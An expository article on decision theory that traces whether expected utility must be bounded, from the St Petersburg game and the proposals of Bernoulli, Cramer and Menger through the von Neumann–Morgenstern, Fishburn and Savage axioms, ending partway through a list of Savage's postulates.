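# Bounded utility in expected-utility theory and the assumption of a worst outcome

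## Utility functions, bounds and the St Petersburg game

Expected-utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of a choice and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists use the theory to model insurance and investment, and philosophers treat it as a candidate for what rationality requires. Neither use settles whether utility is bounded, meaning that it has both a ceiling and a floor, or keeps rising as long as outcomes keep getting better. An agent whose utility has no ceiling will accept a given sacrifice for any chance above zero, however small, if the prize is good enough, whereas an agent with bounded utility will regard some chances as too small whatever the prize.

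The postulates of the statistician Leonard Savage, the best-known foundation for expected-utility theory, imply that utility is bounded above and below. But the dispute about bounds began much earlier, with a gambling problem from 1713. Understanding the problem requires a few definitions.

### Outcomes, lotteries and acts

An outcome is whatever the agent ends up with: a sum of money, a state of health, a whole future life. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, with probabilities that the agent knows in advance, as with dice and coins. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, the lottery is simple. A simple lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, x_k with probabilities p₁, …, p_k has the expected utility

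p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + p_k u(x_k),

and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when this sum is larger. With infinitely many possible outcomes the sum becomes an infinite series, which may have no finite value. All the trouble below starts there.

Outside casinos, decision problems rarely come with probabilities, so Savage started with states instead. A state is one full way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state (Savage called outcomes "consequences"). Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe an agent's options in the same way in *Infinite Prospects*. In a coin game, the states are the possible sequences of heads and tails, and the act of playing assigns a payout to each sequence. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state. Once the agent has probabilities for events, each act yields a lottery, so the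 rest of this section can use lotteries.

Eighteenth-century writers thought of utility as the usefulness or pleasure that goods provide. The modern definition is based on choice. *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) defines utility as the quantity whose mathematical expectation a rational person maximises, so we can infer an agent's utilities from their preferences among gambles. Suppose an agent prefers z to y and y to x, and set u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 1. Let p be the probability at which the agent is indifferent between y for sure and a gamble that gives z with probability p and x otherwise. The two options have equal expected utility, so 1 = p·u(z), and u(z) = 1/p. If p is 1/50, for example, z has a utility of 50.

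The only arbitrary step was the choice of 0 and 1. A different choice would have produced another function, v = a·u + b with a positive, just as Fahrenheit rescales Celsius. Because probabilities sum to one, the expectation of v is a times the expectation of u, plus b, so both functions rank gambles the same way.

Changing the zero or unit of a utility function doesn't affect whether it is bounded. If u stays between m and M, then v stays between am + b and aM + b, and if u is unbounded, so is v. Other transformations can make an unbounded function bounded. For example, w and w/(1 + w) rank sums of money identically, but only the second has an upper bound. They can rank gambles differently, though. Suppose an agent must choose between one ducat for sure and an even chance of three ducats or nothing. Under the first function, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5 and the sure ducat has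 a utility of 1, so the agent gambles. Under the second, the values are 0.375 and 0.5, so the agent takes the ducat. Whether someone's utility is bounded is therefore a fact about their attitude to risk, and we can't determine it from their preferences among sure things alone.

Put in terms of preferences, a bound looks like this. Suppose again that u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 1, and that nothing has a utility above 50. A 1-in-100 chance of any prize at all, with x otherwise, then has an expected utility of at most one half, and the agent keeps y. Remove the ceiling and, for every chance however tiny, some prize makes it worth giving up y. (Whether that is a mad way to live is the subject of a later section.)

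### Ceilings, floors, best and worst outcomes

Utility can be bounded above but not below, or the reverse. It can also be bounded above without there being a best outcome, or bounded below without there being a worst one. An outcome is worst if the agent weakly prefers every other outcome to it. A few utility functions for wealth w illustrate these distinctions.

| Utility of wealth | Bounded above | Bounded below | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
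|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, for w ≥ 0 | no | yes | none | w = 0 |
| w/(1 + w), for w ≥ 0 | yes | yes | none | w = 0 |
| log w, for w > 0 | no | no | none | none |
| −1/w, for w > 0 | yes | no | none | none |
| w up to 2^24, constant beyond | yes | yes | any w ≥ 2^24 | w = 0 |

If there is a worst outcome, utility is bounded below, because that outcome has a finite utility and no outcome has a lower one. Utility can still be unbounded above, as in the first row. Utility can also be bounded below without a worst outcome. If w = 0 is removed from the second row, utility still never falls below zero, but for every outcome there is a worse one.

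Unbounded utility is also different from infinite utility. The function in the first row takes only finite values but has no largest one, just as there is no largest whole number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* blurs this distinction in its discussion of the axioms, where the argument goes from the premise that no object has infinite value to the conclusion that utility must be bounded. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the function in the first row is a counterexample.

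### The game

In September 1713 the Basel mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli sent some problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in Paris. Richard Pulskamp has translated their letters in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In one problem, a player throws a die until a six comes up and receives 1, 2, 4, 8, … coins according to whether this happens on the first, second, third or fourth throw, and so on. Montmort replied that the problem presented no difficulty, and Bernoulli told him he should have worked it out. Let x be the value of the game. If the first throw is not a six, every prize doubles, so the rest of the game is worth 2x. This gives x = (1 + 5·2x)/6, so x = −1/4. The calculation gives a negative value to a game in which the player can only win coins, and Bernoulli took this as a sign that its true value was "more than infinity".

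Gabriel Cramer, a Genevan mathematician, replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published that version in the journal of the St Petersburg academy in 1738. The game takes its name from the journal. In Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (translated in 1954), Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and in general 2^(n−1) ducats if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2^n. Each possible length of the game therefore adds

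(1/2^n) × 2^(n−1) = 1/2

ducat to the expected payout, and there are infinitely many possible lengths. The sum is infinite. Yet half of all games pay a single ducat, three quarters pay at most two, and only one in 32 pays more than sixteen. Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

Russell and Isaacs reach the same conclusion without an infinite sum, by comparing the full game with truncated games that end with no payout if heads has not come up within n tosses. In Daniel Bernoulli's version, the truncated game has an expected payout of n/2 ducats, so anyone who values money linearly should value it at that amount. The full game is never worse than the truncated one and sometimes better, so it must be worth more than n/2 ducats. Since n can be any number, the full game is worth more than any number of ducats, although every possible payout is finite.

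### Bernoulli's logarithm and Cramer's two proposals

Daniel Bernoulli thought a gamble should be valued by averaging the usefulness of the money to the person, not the money itself. He gave the example of a very poor man holding a ticket with an even chance of nothing or 20,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought this man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, while a rich man would be ill-advised not to buy it at that price. He supposed that a small gain in wealth increases utility by an amount inversely proportional to the wealth the person already has. This makes utility logarithmic, so someone who starts with a and ends with x has utility b·log(x/a). Bernoulli did not need to specify b because it cancels from both sides of his equation, which again reflects the free choice of unit.

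For a player with no other wealth the expected utility of the game is

(1/2)log 1 + (1/4)log 2 + (1/8)log 4 + (1/16)log 8 + … = log 2 × (0 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …).

The bracket sums to 1, so the expected utility is log 2. That is the utility of two ducats, so the infinite game is worth two ducats. Bernoulli gives its value as about three ducats for someone who already has ten, about four for someone with a hundred, and about six for someone with a thousand. Paul would be equally happy with the right to play or with the sum given for his level of wealth. The price he should pay for that right is slightly different, because paying makes him poorer before the coin is tossed, but the difference is tiny when his fortune is large.

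Cramer had reached the same idea ten years earlier, and Bernoulli printed his letter. Cramer first proposed a cap on the value of winnings, because a sensible man, he wrote, gets no more pleasure from the huge sums at the hundredth toss than from ten or twenty million coins. He counted every sum above 2^24 = 16,777,216 as equal to 2^24. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a coin each, for a total of 12. All later tosses together have probability 1/2^24 and are worth 2^24, which adds 1, so the game is worth 13 coins. Bernoulli objected that the answer should be 12, but 13 is correct. Karl Menger, who annotated the translation two centuries later, called Bernoulli's argument obscure.

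The cap is a bounded utility function, probably the first that anyone wrote down for this purpose. Cramer did not much like it. A hundred million coins do bring more pleasure than ten million, he admitted, if not ten times more. That is an objection to the flat top, though, and not to a bound. A function like w/(1 + w) always rises and still has a ceiling. Cramer went another way and tried the square root, under which the expected utility is

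(1/2)√1 + (1/4)√2 + (1/8)√4 + … = √2 / (2(√2 − 1)) ≈ 1.71.

The sum of money with that utility is 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 coins. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility, but in Cramer's letter it is the price.)

The logarithm and the square root are both unbounded, but they give this particular game a finite expected utility because the utility of the prizes grows more slowly than their probabilities shrink.

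Nicolas Bernoulli granted that Cramer's answer shows why nobody need pay an infinite price, but he denied that it gives the true reason for the gap between the calculation and common opinion. He told Cramer that people refuse to pay twenty coins because they are nearly certain to lose by it. They treat a 1-in-32 chance of a large win as no chance at all, and don't consider the uselessness of enormous fortunes. Cramer answered that he had not been guessing at other people's motives. He wanted a reason to persuade himself, and he could at least ask himself how much money would be enough, whereas nobody can say how small a probability must be to count as zero. In 1732 Nicolas raised a different objection with his cousin Daniel. According to Daniel, Nicolas did not object to the theory as a guide for a man weighing his own prospects. But Nicolas thought the question was what one player justly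 owes another for the chance, which has nothing to do with the pleasure money brings. The three men were arguably answering different questions, and modern theory has mostly taken up Cramer's.

### Running out of money

A quicker reply to the puzzle is that no bank could pay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that anyone offering the game is a liar. Ole Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, calculates that limiting payouts to a billion dollars cuts the expected payout from infinity to 15 dollars, or to nearly 16 if games that would exceed the limit still pay the full billion.

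A limit on money is different from a limit on utility, but Cramer conflates them in his letter. He supposes that sums above 2^24 are all the same to the player, "or rather" that the player can never receive more than 2^24. The calculation gives 13 either way, so the difference is easy to miss. The second supposition changes the game but leaves the player's utility function alone. A player with linear utility will pay only a modest price if the bank's funds are small, but would pay any price if the bank could cover every prize.

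Prizes also don't have to be money. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, the economist Robert Aumann suggested entering a monastery, climbing a mountain, or doing research with possibly spectacular results. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) dismisses the question of bounds as practically irrelevant because financial wealth will always be finite. That may be fair for a theory of investment, but it does not help with other kinds of outcomes, and "always finite" is a weaker condition than "bounded".

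### Menger rebuilds the game

Karl Menger was a Viennese mathematician and the son of the economist Carl Menger. He had essentially finished his essay on the game by 1923, according to his own note to *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979), and he presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. It wasn't published until 1934. *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger* attributes the delay to the editor of the obvious journal for it, who thought it had too many formulas.

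Menger argued that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility resolves the original game but not similar games whose payouts grow faster. Suppose utility is logarithmic, and let the payout for a first heads on toss n be exp(2^n) ducats instead of 2^(n−1). For a player with no other wealth, the logarithm of that payout is 2^n. Each toss now contributes (1/2^n) × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite again. The payouts have to grow very fast for this to happen. The first five are about 7, 55, 2,981, nearly nine million and 79 trillion ducats. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tabulates a variant in which the tenth prize in dollars is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. Menger's own payouts were W·exp(2^n) − W, where W is the player's initial wealth, so that a win on toss n multiplies the player's fortune by exp(2^n).

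Seidl's *The Petersburg Paradox* (2012) makes Menger's trick clear by separating two functions, one from the number of tosses to the winnings and one from the winnings to their utility. D'Alembert's ratio test can then show whether the resulting expected-utility series converges. The sum is finite if the ratio of each term to the one before it tends to a limit below 1. In the original game, that limit is 1/2 for logarithmic utility and about 0.71 for square-root utility. Menger keeps the utility function but makes the winnings grow faster with the number of tosses, until the ratio is back at 1.

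The same construction works for any utility function without a ceiling. For each n, some outcome must have a utility of at least 2^n, since otherwise 2^n would be a ceiling. If that outcome is the prize for a first heads on toss n, every toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Kenneth Arrow put the argument in this general form in 1951, and Peters (2011) quotes him in *Menger 1934 revisited*. If utility has no floor, using penalties instead of prizes makes the expected utility negative infinity. Conversely, if utility stays between m and M, so does every expected utility, and no payout scheme can make it infinite. *The Petersburg Paradox at 300* credits Menger with finding that bounded utility is necessary and sufficient to rule out infinite expected utilities.

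Peters thinks Menger was wrong and raises two objections. First, Menger's player cannot lose, because even the worst result, heads at once, pays more than six times his whole fortune. Peters therefore finds it odd that Menger says no normal person would risk his fortune on the game. Second, Menger left out the ticket price. Under logarithmic utility, the loss of utility from buying the ticket grows without limit as the price approaches everything the player owns, and this can offset the infinite expected gain in utility from the payouts. Peters concludes that Bernoulli's player would decline the game at some finite price.

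The first complaint is correct, but it is easily met by making the payouts exp(2^n) ducats whatever the player's wealth, a version Peters himself considers. If the player has a million ducats, the second complaint then loses most of its force. By the usual reckoning, which compares expected utility after the game with utility before it, this player should refuse only when the price reaches about 1,000,007 ducats, the point at which an immediate heads would leave nothing. At a price of exactly one million the player should buy, and will end up with less than 3,000 ducats seven times out of eight. The logarithm therefore does produce a cut-off, but one too high to explain caution. With Cramer's square root, losing everything costs only a finite amount of utility, so there is no second infinity. If the payouts are 4^n, a square-root player with a million ducats will pay all of it for a ticket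 that returns at least that much one time in 512.

Peters favors the logarithm for a separate reason. He interprets it as the growth rate of wealth over many rounds, not as a utility. He grants that this interpretation assumes the player can face equivalent lotteries repeatedly, and that the assumption fails for Menger's game.

Menger's construction shows that if utility is unbounded, some lottery has infinite expected utility. Concluding that utility must be bounded requires a further premise, that no rational agent could value a lottery that way. In Arrow's summary, the support for this premise is that paying any finite amount for such a lottery is "contrary to intuition". Someone who doesn't share the intuition can accept the infinite value, and someone who does can still reject a different assumption, such as that a lottery with infinitely many prizes is a real option, or that expected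 utility is the right guide to such a lottery as well as to simple ones. Menger himself seems not to have relied on a bound alone. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, he proposed a ceiling on utility but explained how people actually behave by their habit of underrating very small probabilities.

One drawback of the bound is that it rules out the logarithm, the square root and every other function that increases without limit, and economists have found many of those functions the most convenient to work with. Arrow acknowledged in 1974 that Menger's result had met "a good deal of resistance". That resistance would be reasonable if intuitions about a coin game were the only support for the result, but the stronger case for a bound comes from axioms about preference that do not refer to the game.

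## Bounded and unbounded utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard axioms for preferences among lotteries in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). These axioms don't imply that utility is bounded. To derive a bound, we must either extend them from lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes to lotteries with infinitely many, or strengthen the continuity axiom. Both steps require premises that a defender of unbounded utility can deny, though some are much harder to deny than others.

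### The three axioms

Later writers simplified the original axioms. The version below follows Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. It relies on a single way of combining lotteries. If A and C are lotteries and p is a probability, the mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives each outcome p times its probability under A plus 1 − p times its probability under C. We can think of it as a gamble in two stages, where a biased coin decides whether the agent plays A or C. The axioms are:

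1. **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two lotteries, and both preference and indifference are transitive.
2. **Independence.** If the agent prefers B to A, then they prefer pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
3. **Continuity**, also called the Archimedean condition. If the agent prefers C to B and B to A, then some mixture of A and C is worse than B and some other mixture of them is better than B. Both mixtures must give A and C some weight.

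An agent's preferences among simple lotteries satisfy all three conditions exactly when the agent ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u on outcomes. As before, u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Each of the axioms is open to dispute. Fishburn objects to ordering that someone may prefer 36 dollars to 35 but be indifferent between either sum and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, so that indifference isn't transitive. The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer 500,000 dollars for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of 500,000. The two choices differ only in the 89% of cases that the agent's decision doesn't affect, where the agent gets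 500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires the same preference both times. Allais thought the axiom was at fault, while Savage thought that people who noticed the conflict would want to revise their preferences.

Fishburn tests continuity with a choice between one dollar for sure and a gamble that pays two dollars unless a coin lands heads n times in a row, in which case the agent is executed. Anyone who would choose the sure dollar for every n violates the axiom. With 100 tosses, the chance of execution is about 1 in 10^30, and Fishburn expects that many people would accept the gamble for some large n. He mentions the common argument that we already take small risks of death when we cross the street.

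### Why simple lotteries set no limit

An agent whose utility is linear in money, with u(w) = w for every sum w ≥ 0, ranks simple lotteries by their average payout. This ranking is an ordering because averages are real numbers. It satisfies independence because the average payout of pA + (1 − p)C is p times that of A plus 1 − p times that of C, so mixing the same C into both A and B in the same proportion leaves their order unchanged.

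Continuity holds too, although the agent's utility has no ceiling. If the outcomes are nothing, one ducat and a prize of w ducats, with w larger than one, then a chance of the prize is worth less than the one ducat when it is smaller than 1/w, and more when it is larger. For example, the agent would not give up the ducat for a 1 in two million chance of a million ducats. Continuity requires only that for each prize some chance is too small, not that one chance is too small for every prize, which would be true only if utility had a ceiling.

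The same freedom appears when we measure utilities from preferences. With u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 1 as before, an outcome better than y has utility 1/p if the agent is indifferent between y and a gamble that gives the better outcome with chance p and x otherwise. For an outcome z worse than x, we find the p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives y with chance p and z otherwise. Then 0 = p + (1 − p)u(z), so u(z) = −p/(1 − p). An agent who needs a 98% chance of y to compensate for a 2% chance of z gives z a utility of −49. In both cases the axioms require p to lie strictly between 0 and 1 but allow it to be arbitrarily close to either, so they set no upper or lower bound on utility.

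### Values for infinite lotteries

The St Petersburg game isn't a simple lottery, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose that we now apply the three axioms to all lotteries with countably many possible outcomes. They still yield a real number U(A) for every lottery A, and U respects finite mixtures:

U(pA + (1 − p)C) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(C).

However, U(A) need not equal the expected utility of A if the lottery A has infinitely many outcomes. We can build a simple lottery, one with finitely many outcomes, from sure outcomes in finitely many steps of mixing, so the utilities of the outcomes determine its value. We cannot build a lottery with infinitely many outcomes this way, and Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, conclude that the utilities of its outcomes do not in principle determine its value.

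In one of Fishburn's examples, an agent is indifferent among all outcomes, so every outcome has utility 0, but it gives some infinite lotteries over those outcomes a value of 1. This agent satisfies all three axioms. An online forum post, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, constructs a similar agent and uses the name "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis" for the further claim that a rational agent maximises expected utility for infinite lotteries as well. Given that hypothesis, Menger's construction rules out unbounded utility, because it produces a lottery whose expected utility isn't a real number. But the hypothesis is a strong assumption, and we can prove the bound from weaker ones.

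### How countable mixtures force a bound

In 1954, the statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick considered preferences over all lotteries with countably many outcomes. Fishburn (1967) adopted their setting in *Bounded Expected Utility*, and the proof below is from the chapter of his 1970 book that grew out of that article. The proof needs three premises. First, the agent's ranking must include countable mixtures, so if it contains the lotteries A₁, A₂, … and the weights w₁, w₂, … sum to one, it also contains w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …. Second, every lottery must have a real value U that respects finite mixtures, which follows from the three axioms. Third, a weak form of dominance must hold: if every possible outcome of a lottery is better than y, the lottery is at least as good as y, and if every possible outcome is worse than y, the lottery is no better than y.

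Suppose that utility has no ceiling. As in Menger's construction, we can choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … such that u(x_n) is at least 2^n, and we can make each one better than the one before. Let L be the lottery that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and in general x_n with probability 2^−n. For any whole number N, we can split L after its first N outcomes:

L = 2^−1 x₁ + 2^−2 x₂ + … + 2^−N x_N + 2^−N T_N.

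Here T_N is the tail of L, treated as a lottery in its own right. It gives x_(N+1) with probability 1/2, x_(N+2) with probability 1/4, and so on. The right-hand side mixes only finitely many lotteries, so

U(L) = 2^−1 u(x₁) + … + 2^−N u(x_N) + 2^−N U(T_N).

Each of the first N terms is at least 1, because u(x_n) is at least 2^n. Every outcome in the tail is better than x₁, so U(T_N) is at least u(x₁) by dominance. Therefore

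U(L) ≥ N + 2^−N u(x₁),

and since u(x₁) is positive, U(L) is greater than N. But N could have been any whole number, and no real number is greater than all of them. So utility has a ceiling. The same argument with worse and worse outcomes shows that it has a floor.

This argument is better than Menger's because it relies on continuity, applied to L itself, rather than on the intuition that no lottery is infinitely valuable. It doesn't assume that the value of L is its expected utility, or depend on anyone's reluctance to pay a high price for a coin game. Take an outcome x₀ that is worse than x₁ and has a utility of 0. Continuity requires that some positive chance of L, with x₀ otherwise, be worse than x₁. But any positive chance p of L, however small, is worth more than pN for every N, so it is better than x₁. Anyone who treats L as infinitely good must therefore give up continuity for infinite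 lotteries.

Given the bound, the extended hypothesis follows, at least for lotteries with countably many outcomes. If we split such a lottery after its first N outcomes, its value and its expected utility can differ only by the probability of the tail times the gap between the tail's value and the tail's expected utility. Fishburn shows that this gap is bounded. The probability of the tail shrinks to zero as N grows, so the difference must be zero. He has to assume that the agent prefers some outcome to another, which excludes the agent who is indifferent among all outcomes but values some lotteries more than others. Dominance does not exclude this agent, because it applies only when one outcome is better than another.

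### Dropping dominance or continuity

Someone who wants unbounded utility has to reject one of the premises, and dominance is a poor one to reject. Fishburn proves that without dominance an agent can have u(x) = x for the outcomes 1, 2, 3, … and still give every lottery over them a real value. Let x_n be 2^n ducats, and suppose that such an agent gives L a value of 0. The equation for U(L), split after three outcomes, becomes 0 = 3 + U(T₃)/8, so U(T₃) = −24. The agent therefore prefers a single ducat to T₃, even though T₃ never pays less than 16 ducats.

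Rejecting continuity looks more promising. Fishburn's weak form of dominance allows the agent to treat L as infinitely better than any of its prizes. But Blackwell and Girshick used a stronger condition: if B_n is at least as good as A_n for every n, and better for some n with positive weight, then the mixture of all the B_n must be better than the mixture of all the A_n with the same weights. Russell and Isaacs call this Countable Independence, and a later section covers whether rationality requires it.

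Under Countable Independence, the infinitely good lottery is impossible too. If we replace the tail of L with x₁, we get a simple lottery that is no better than L and has a utility above N. Since N can be as large as we like, L is better than each of its prizes. Mixing copies of L with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives L, and so does mixing x₁, x₂, x₃, … with the same weights. But each copy of L is better than the corresponding prize, so L would have to be better than itself.

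Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, works out which preferences satisfy Countable Independence. If continuity also holds, they are exactly the preferences that a bounded real-valued utility function represents, a result Russell credits to Blackwell and Girshick and to Peter Hammond. Without continuity, the agent's utilities are sequences of real numbers, possibly infinitely long, with each number staying within fixed limits. The agent compares two sequences by their first numbers, uses the second numbers to break a tie, and so on, as in alphabetical order. One outcome can then be infinitely better than another. For example, an agent might care first about the probability of the best outcome and consider the probability of the second-best only when the first probabilities are equal. But there can't be an endless ascending series of lotteries, each infinitely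 better than the one before, and utilities that are all finite but unbounded are still ruled out.

### Continuity under weak convergence

Another argument that utility is bounded uses only simple lotteries. Economists usually want utility to be continuous in money, so that a tiny change in a payout never causes a jump in its utility, but the three axioms don't guarantee this. A natural way to secure it is to strengthen the continuity axiom using weak convergence. A sequence of lotteries A₁, A₂, … converges weakly to A if the expectation of every bounded continuous function under A_n approaches its expectation under A. Weak continuity requires that, for any such sequence, if every A_n is at least as good as B, then so is A, and likewise for "at most as good as".

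The economist Jean-Michel Grandmont studied this requirement in 1972. Together with ordering and independence, it implies that preferences have an expected-utility representation in which u is continuous and bounded. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, gives an elementary proof. The idea is easiest to see with linear utility. Let A_n be a 1/n chance of 2n ducats and nothing otherwise. Each A_n is worth two ducats on average, so the agent prefers it to one ducat for sure. If f is a bounded function, its expectation under A_n is

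(1 − 1/n)f(0) + (1/n)f(2n),

which approaches f(0), because f(2n) stays within fixed limits while 1/n shrinks to zero. So A_n converges weakly to getting nothing for sure. By weak continuity, nothing would have to be at least as good as one ducat. For any other utility function without a ceiling we can choose prizes that grow fast enough to do the same, and Hosoya's version uses a 2^−n chance of a prize with more than 2^n times the utility of some fixed gain.

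Because no lottery here has more than two possible outcomes, denying that anyone could offer the St Petersburg game doesn't answer the argument. But weak continuity is a much more questionable premise than dominance. The Archimedean condition applies when the prize stays fixed and its probability shrinks. Weak continuity also applies when the prize grows as its probability shrinks, because convergence is defined using only bounded functions. An agent with unbounded utility thinks a large enough prize can make up for a small chance of winning it, however small the chance, and so has no reason to regard A₁, A₂, … as getting closer to nothing. The argument for a bound therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion.

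It is also awkward in practice, because a standard family of utility functions for wealth above zero is (w^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), with log w taking its place when θ = 1, and every member with θ above zero is unbounded. The function is unbounded above if θ is less than 1, below if θ is more than 1, and in both directions if θ equals 1. Hosoya therefore considers weak continuity "too strong for standard applications" and replaces it with a milder condition. This condition uses a growing series of closed sets that together cover the outcomes, each inside the interior of the next, and requires weak continuity only among lotteries whose outcomes all lie within one of the sets. For sums of money from zero upwards, the sets could be 0 to 1 ducat, 0 to 2 ducats, 0 to 3 ducats and so on. The troublesome sequence eventually leaves each of these sets, so the condition no longer applies to it. Together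 with ordering and independence, the milder condition is equivalent to having a continuous utility function, bounded or not. Hosoya's result covers simple lotteries and, under slightly stronger assumptions about the outcomes, lotteries confined to a compact set, such as the sums between two fixed amounts. It does not extend to other lotteries, because an unbounded function may not have an expectation for them.

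Even without weak continuity, utility is still bounded if the ranking includes all infinite lotteries. Spinu and Wakker discuss a 2011 theorem by Freddy Delbaen, Samuel Drapeau and Michael Kupper, who dropped weak continuity because they thought rationality didn't require it. They took outcomes to be numbers in an interval and allowed every countably additive lottery over them, meaning every lottery whose probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events as well as finitely many. They also assumed that shifting probability towards larger outcomes never makes a lottery worse. Together with the three axioms, these assumptions implied expected utility with a bounded utility function.

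### Fishburn's restricted set of lotteries

The remaining option is to deny that the agent's ranking must include every countable mixture. Fishburn (1975) did this in *Unbounded Expected Utility* and looked for axioms necessary and sufficient for expected utility when every lottery in the ranking has a finite expectation. Spinu and Wakker restate the version for countably additive lotteries.

The set of lotteries has to contain every sure outcome and every finite mixture of its members. It must also contain every lottery we get by conditioning a member on an interval of the agent's preferences that has positive probability, which means keeping only the outcomes in that interval and scaling up their probabilities to sum to one. All lotteries over whole numbers of ducats with a finite average payout form such a set. It includes the lottery M that pays n ducats with probability 2^−n, which has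 infinitely many outcomes but an average payout of two ducats. It excludes L, although L is a countable mixture of sure outcomes that are all in the set.

The agent must satisfy the three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on this set, along with two more. One of these is dominance against sure outcomes, which says that a lottery whose outcomes are all at least as good as y is itself at least as good as y, and likewise with "at most as good". This axiom excludes L when utility is linear. If L were in the set, all its tails would be too, since we obtain them by conditioning, and the proof of boundedness would work as before.

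The other axiom concerns lotteries like M, whose prizes have no limit but whose expected utility is finite. It requires that if the agent prefers a lottery A to a simple lottery B, then there is some outcome x such that removing everything better than x from A, and scaling up the remaining probabilities, leaves a lottery at least as good as B. Likewise, if the agent prefers B to A, it must be possible to remove the worst outcomes of A in the same way and leave a lottery no better than B. Without this axiom, an agent with linear utility could value M at 3 instead of 2, with the extra 1 coming from the endless tail as a whole rather than from any particular prize. Dominance doesn't rule this out, because no sure number of ducats is at least as good as every prize in M. The new axiom does, because the agent would prefer M to an even chance of two or three ducats, which is worth 2.5, although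 M with its largest prizes removed always has an average below 2. Fishburn proved that, on a set of the required kind, the agent's values are expected utilities exactly when both additional axioms hold.

This does not imply that utility is bounded. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper describe a family of suitable sets of lotteries. They fix a continuous function ψ that is never below 1 and admit every lottery under which ψ has a finite expectation. If ψ(w) = 1 + w for non-negative sums of money w, the set contains all lotteries with a finite average payout, and both linear and square-root utility are allowed. A utility function that grows exponentially is not allowed, because some lottery in the set would have infinite expected utility. If ψ is constant, every lottery is admitted and utility must again be bounded. Spinu and Wakker show that Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper's result follows from Fishburn's.

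So an agent can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, respect dominance and have unbounded utility, provided that the ranking excludes some lotteries. The difficulty is to justify excluding them, because which ones must go depends on the agent's utility function. The original St Petersburg game has finite expected utility if utility is logarithmic, as Bernoulli proposed, but not if it is linear, and Menger's version has infinite expected utility in both cases. It would be odd if an agent's tastes determined which gambles they could face. A defender can reply that the axioms were meant only for lotteries with finite expected utility, and that an agent who faces other lotteries needs a different theory. That reply is open to someone who starts from lotteries, because the theorist decides which probability distributions to include. It is harder to make within Savage's theory,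 where every function from states to outcomes counts as an act.

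## Why Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded

Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every act, so a theorist can't leave out the St Petersburg game. Savage published seven postulates for such rankings in 1954. He showed that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility, and that the agent's choices reveal both the probabilities and the utilities. He did not notice that the postulates also imply that utility is bounded above and below.

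### The seven postulates

The notation f ≺ g means that the agent prefers g to f, f ~ g means that the agent is indifferent between them, and f ≾ g means that the agent does not prefer f to g. An outcome x also stands for the constant act that gives x in every state. For an event A, fAh is the act that agrees with f in every state in A and with h in all other states, so xAy gives x if A occurs and y if it doesn't.

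The postulates rely on two definitions. "f ≾ g given A" means that fAh ≾ gAh, where P2 ensures that the choice of h makes no difference. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only within it. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, printed the postulates on the book's end papers. In more modern notation they are:

- **P1.** The relation ≾ is complete and transitive. The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
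- **P2**, the sure-thing principle. If fAh ≾ gAh for one act h, then fAh′ ≾ gAh′ for every act h′. Preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they agree.
- **P3.** If A is not null, then xAh ≾ yAh exactly when x ≾ y. A better outcome is an improvement whatever event it is attached to.
- **P4.** If x ≺ y and x′ ≺ y′, then yAx ≾ yBx exactly when y′Ax′ ≾ y′Bx′. An agent who would rather stake one prize on B than on A would do the same with any other prize.
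- **P5.** There are outcomes x and y with x ≺ y.
- **P6.** If f ≺ g, then for every outcome x there is a finite partition of the states such that xCf ≺ g and f ≺ xCg for each event C in the partition.
- **P7.** If f ≾ g(s) given A for every state s in A, then f ≾ g given A. If g(s) ≾ f given A for every s in A, then g ≾ f given A. Here g(s), the outcome of g in state s, counts as a constant act.

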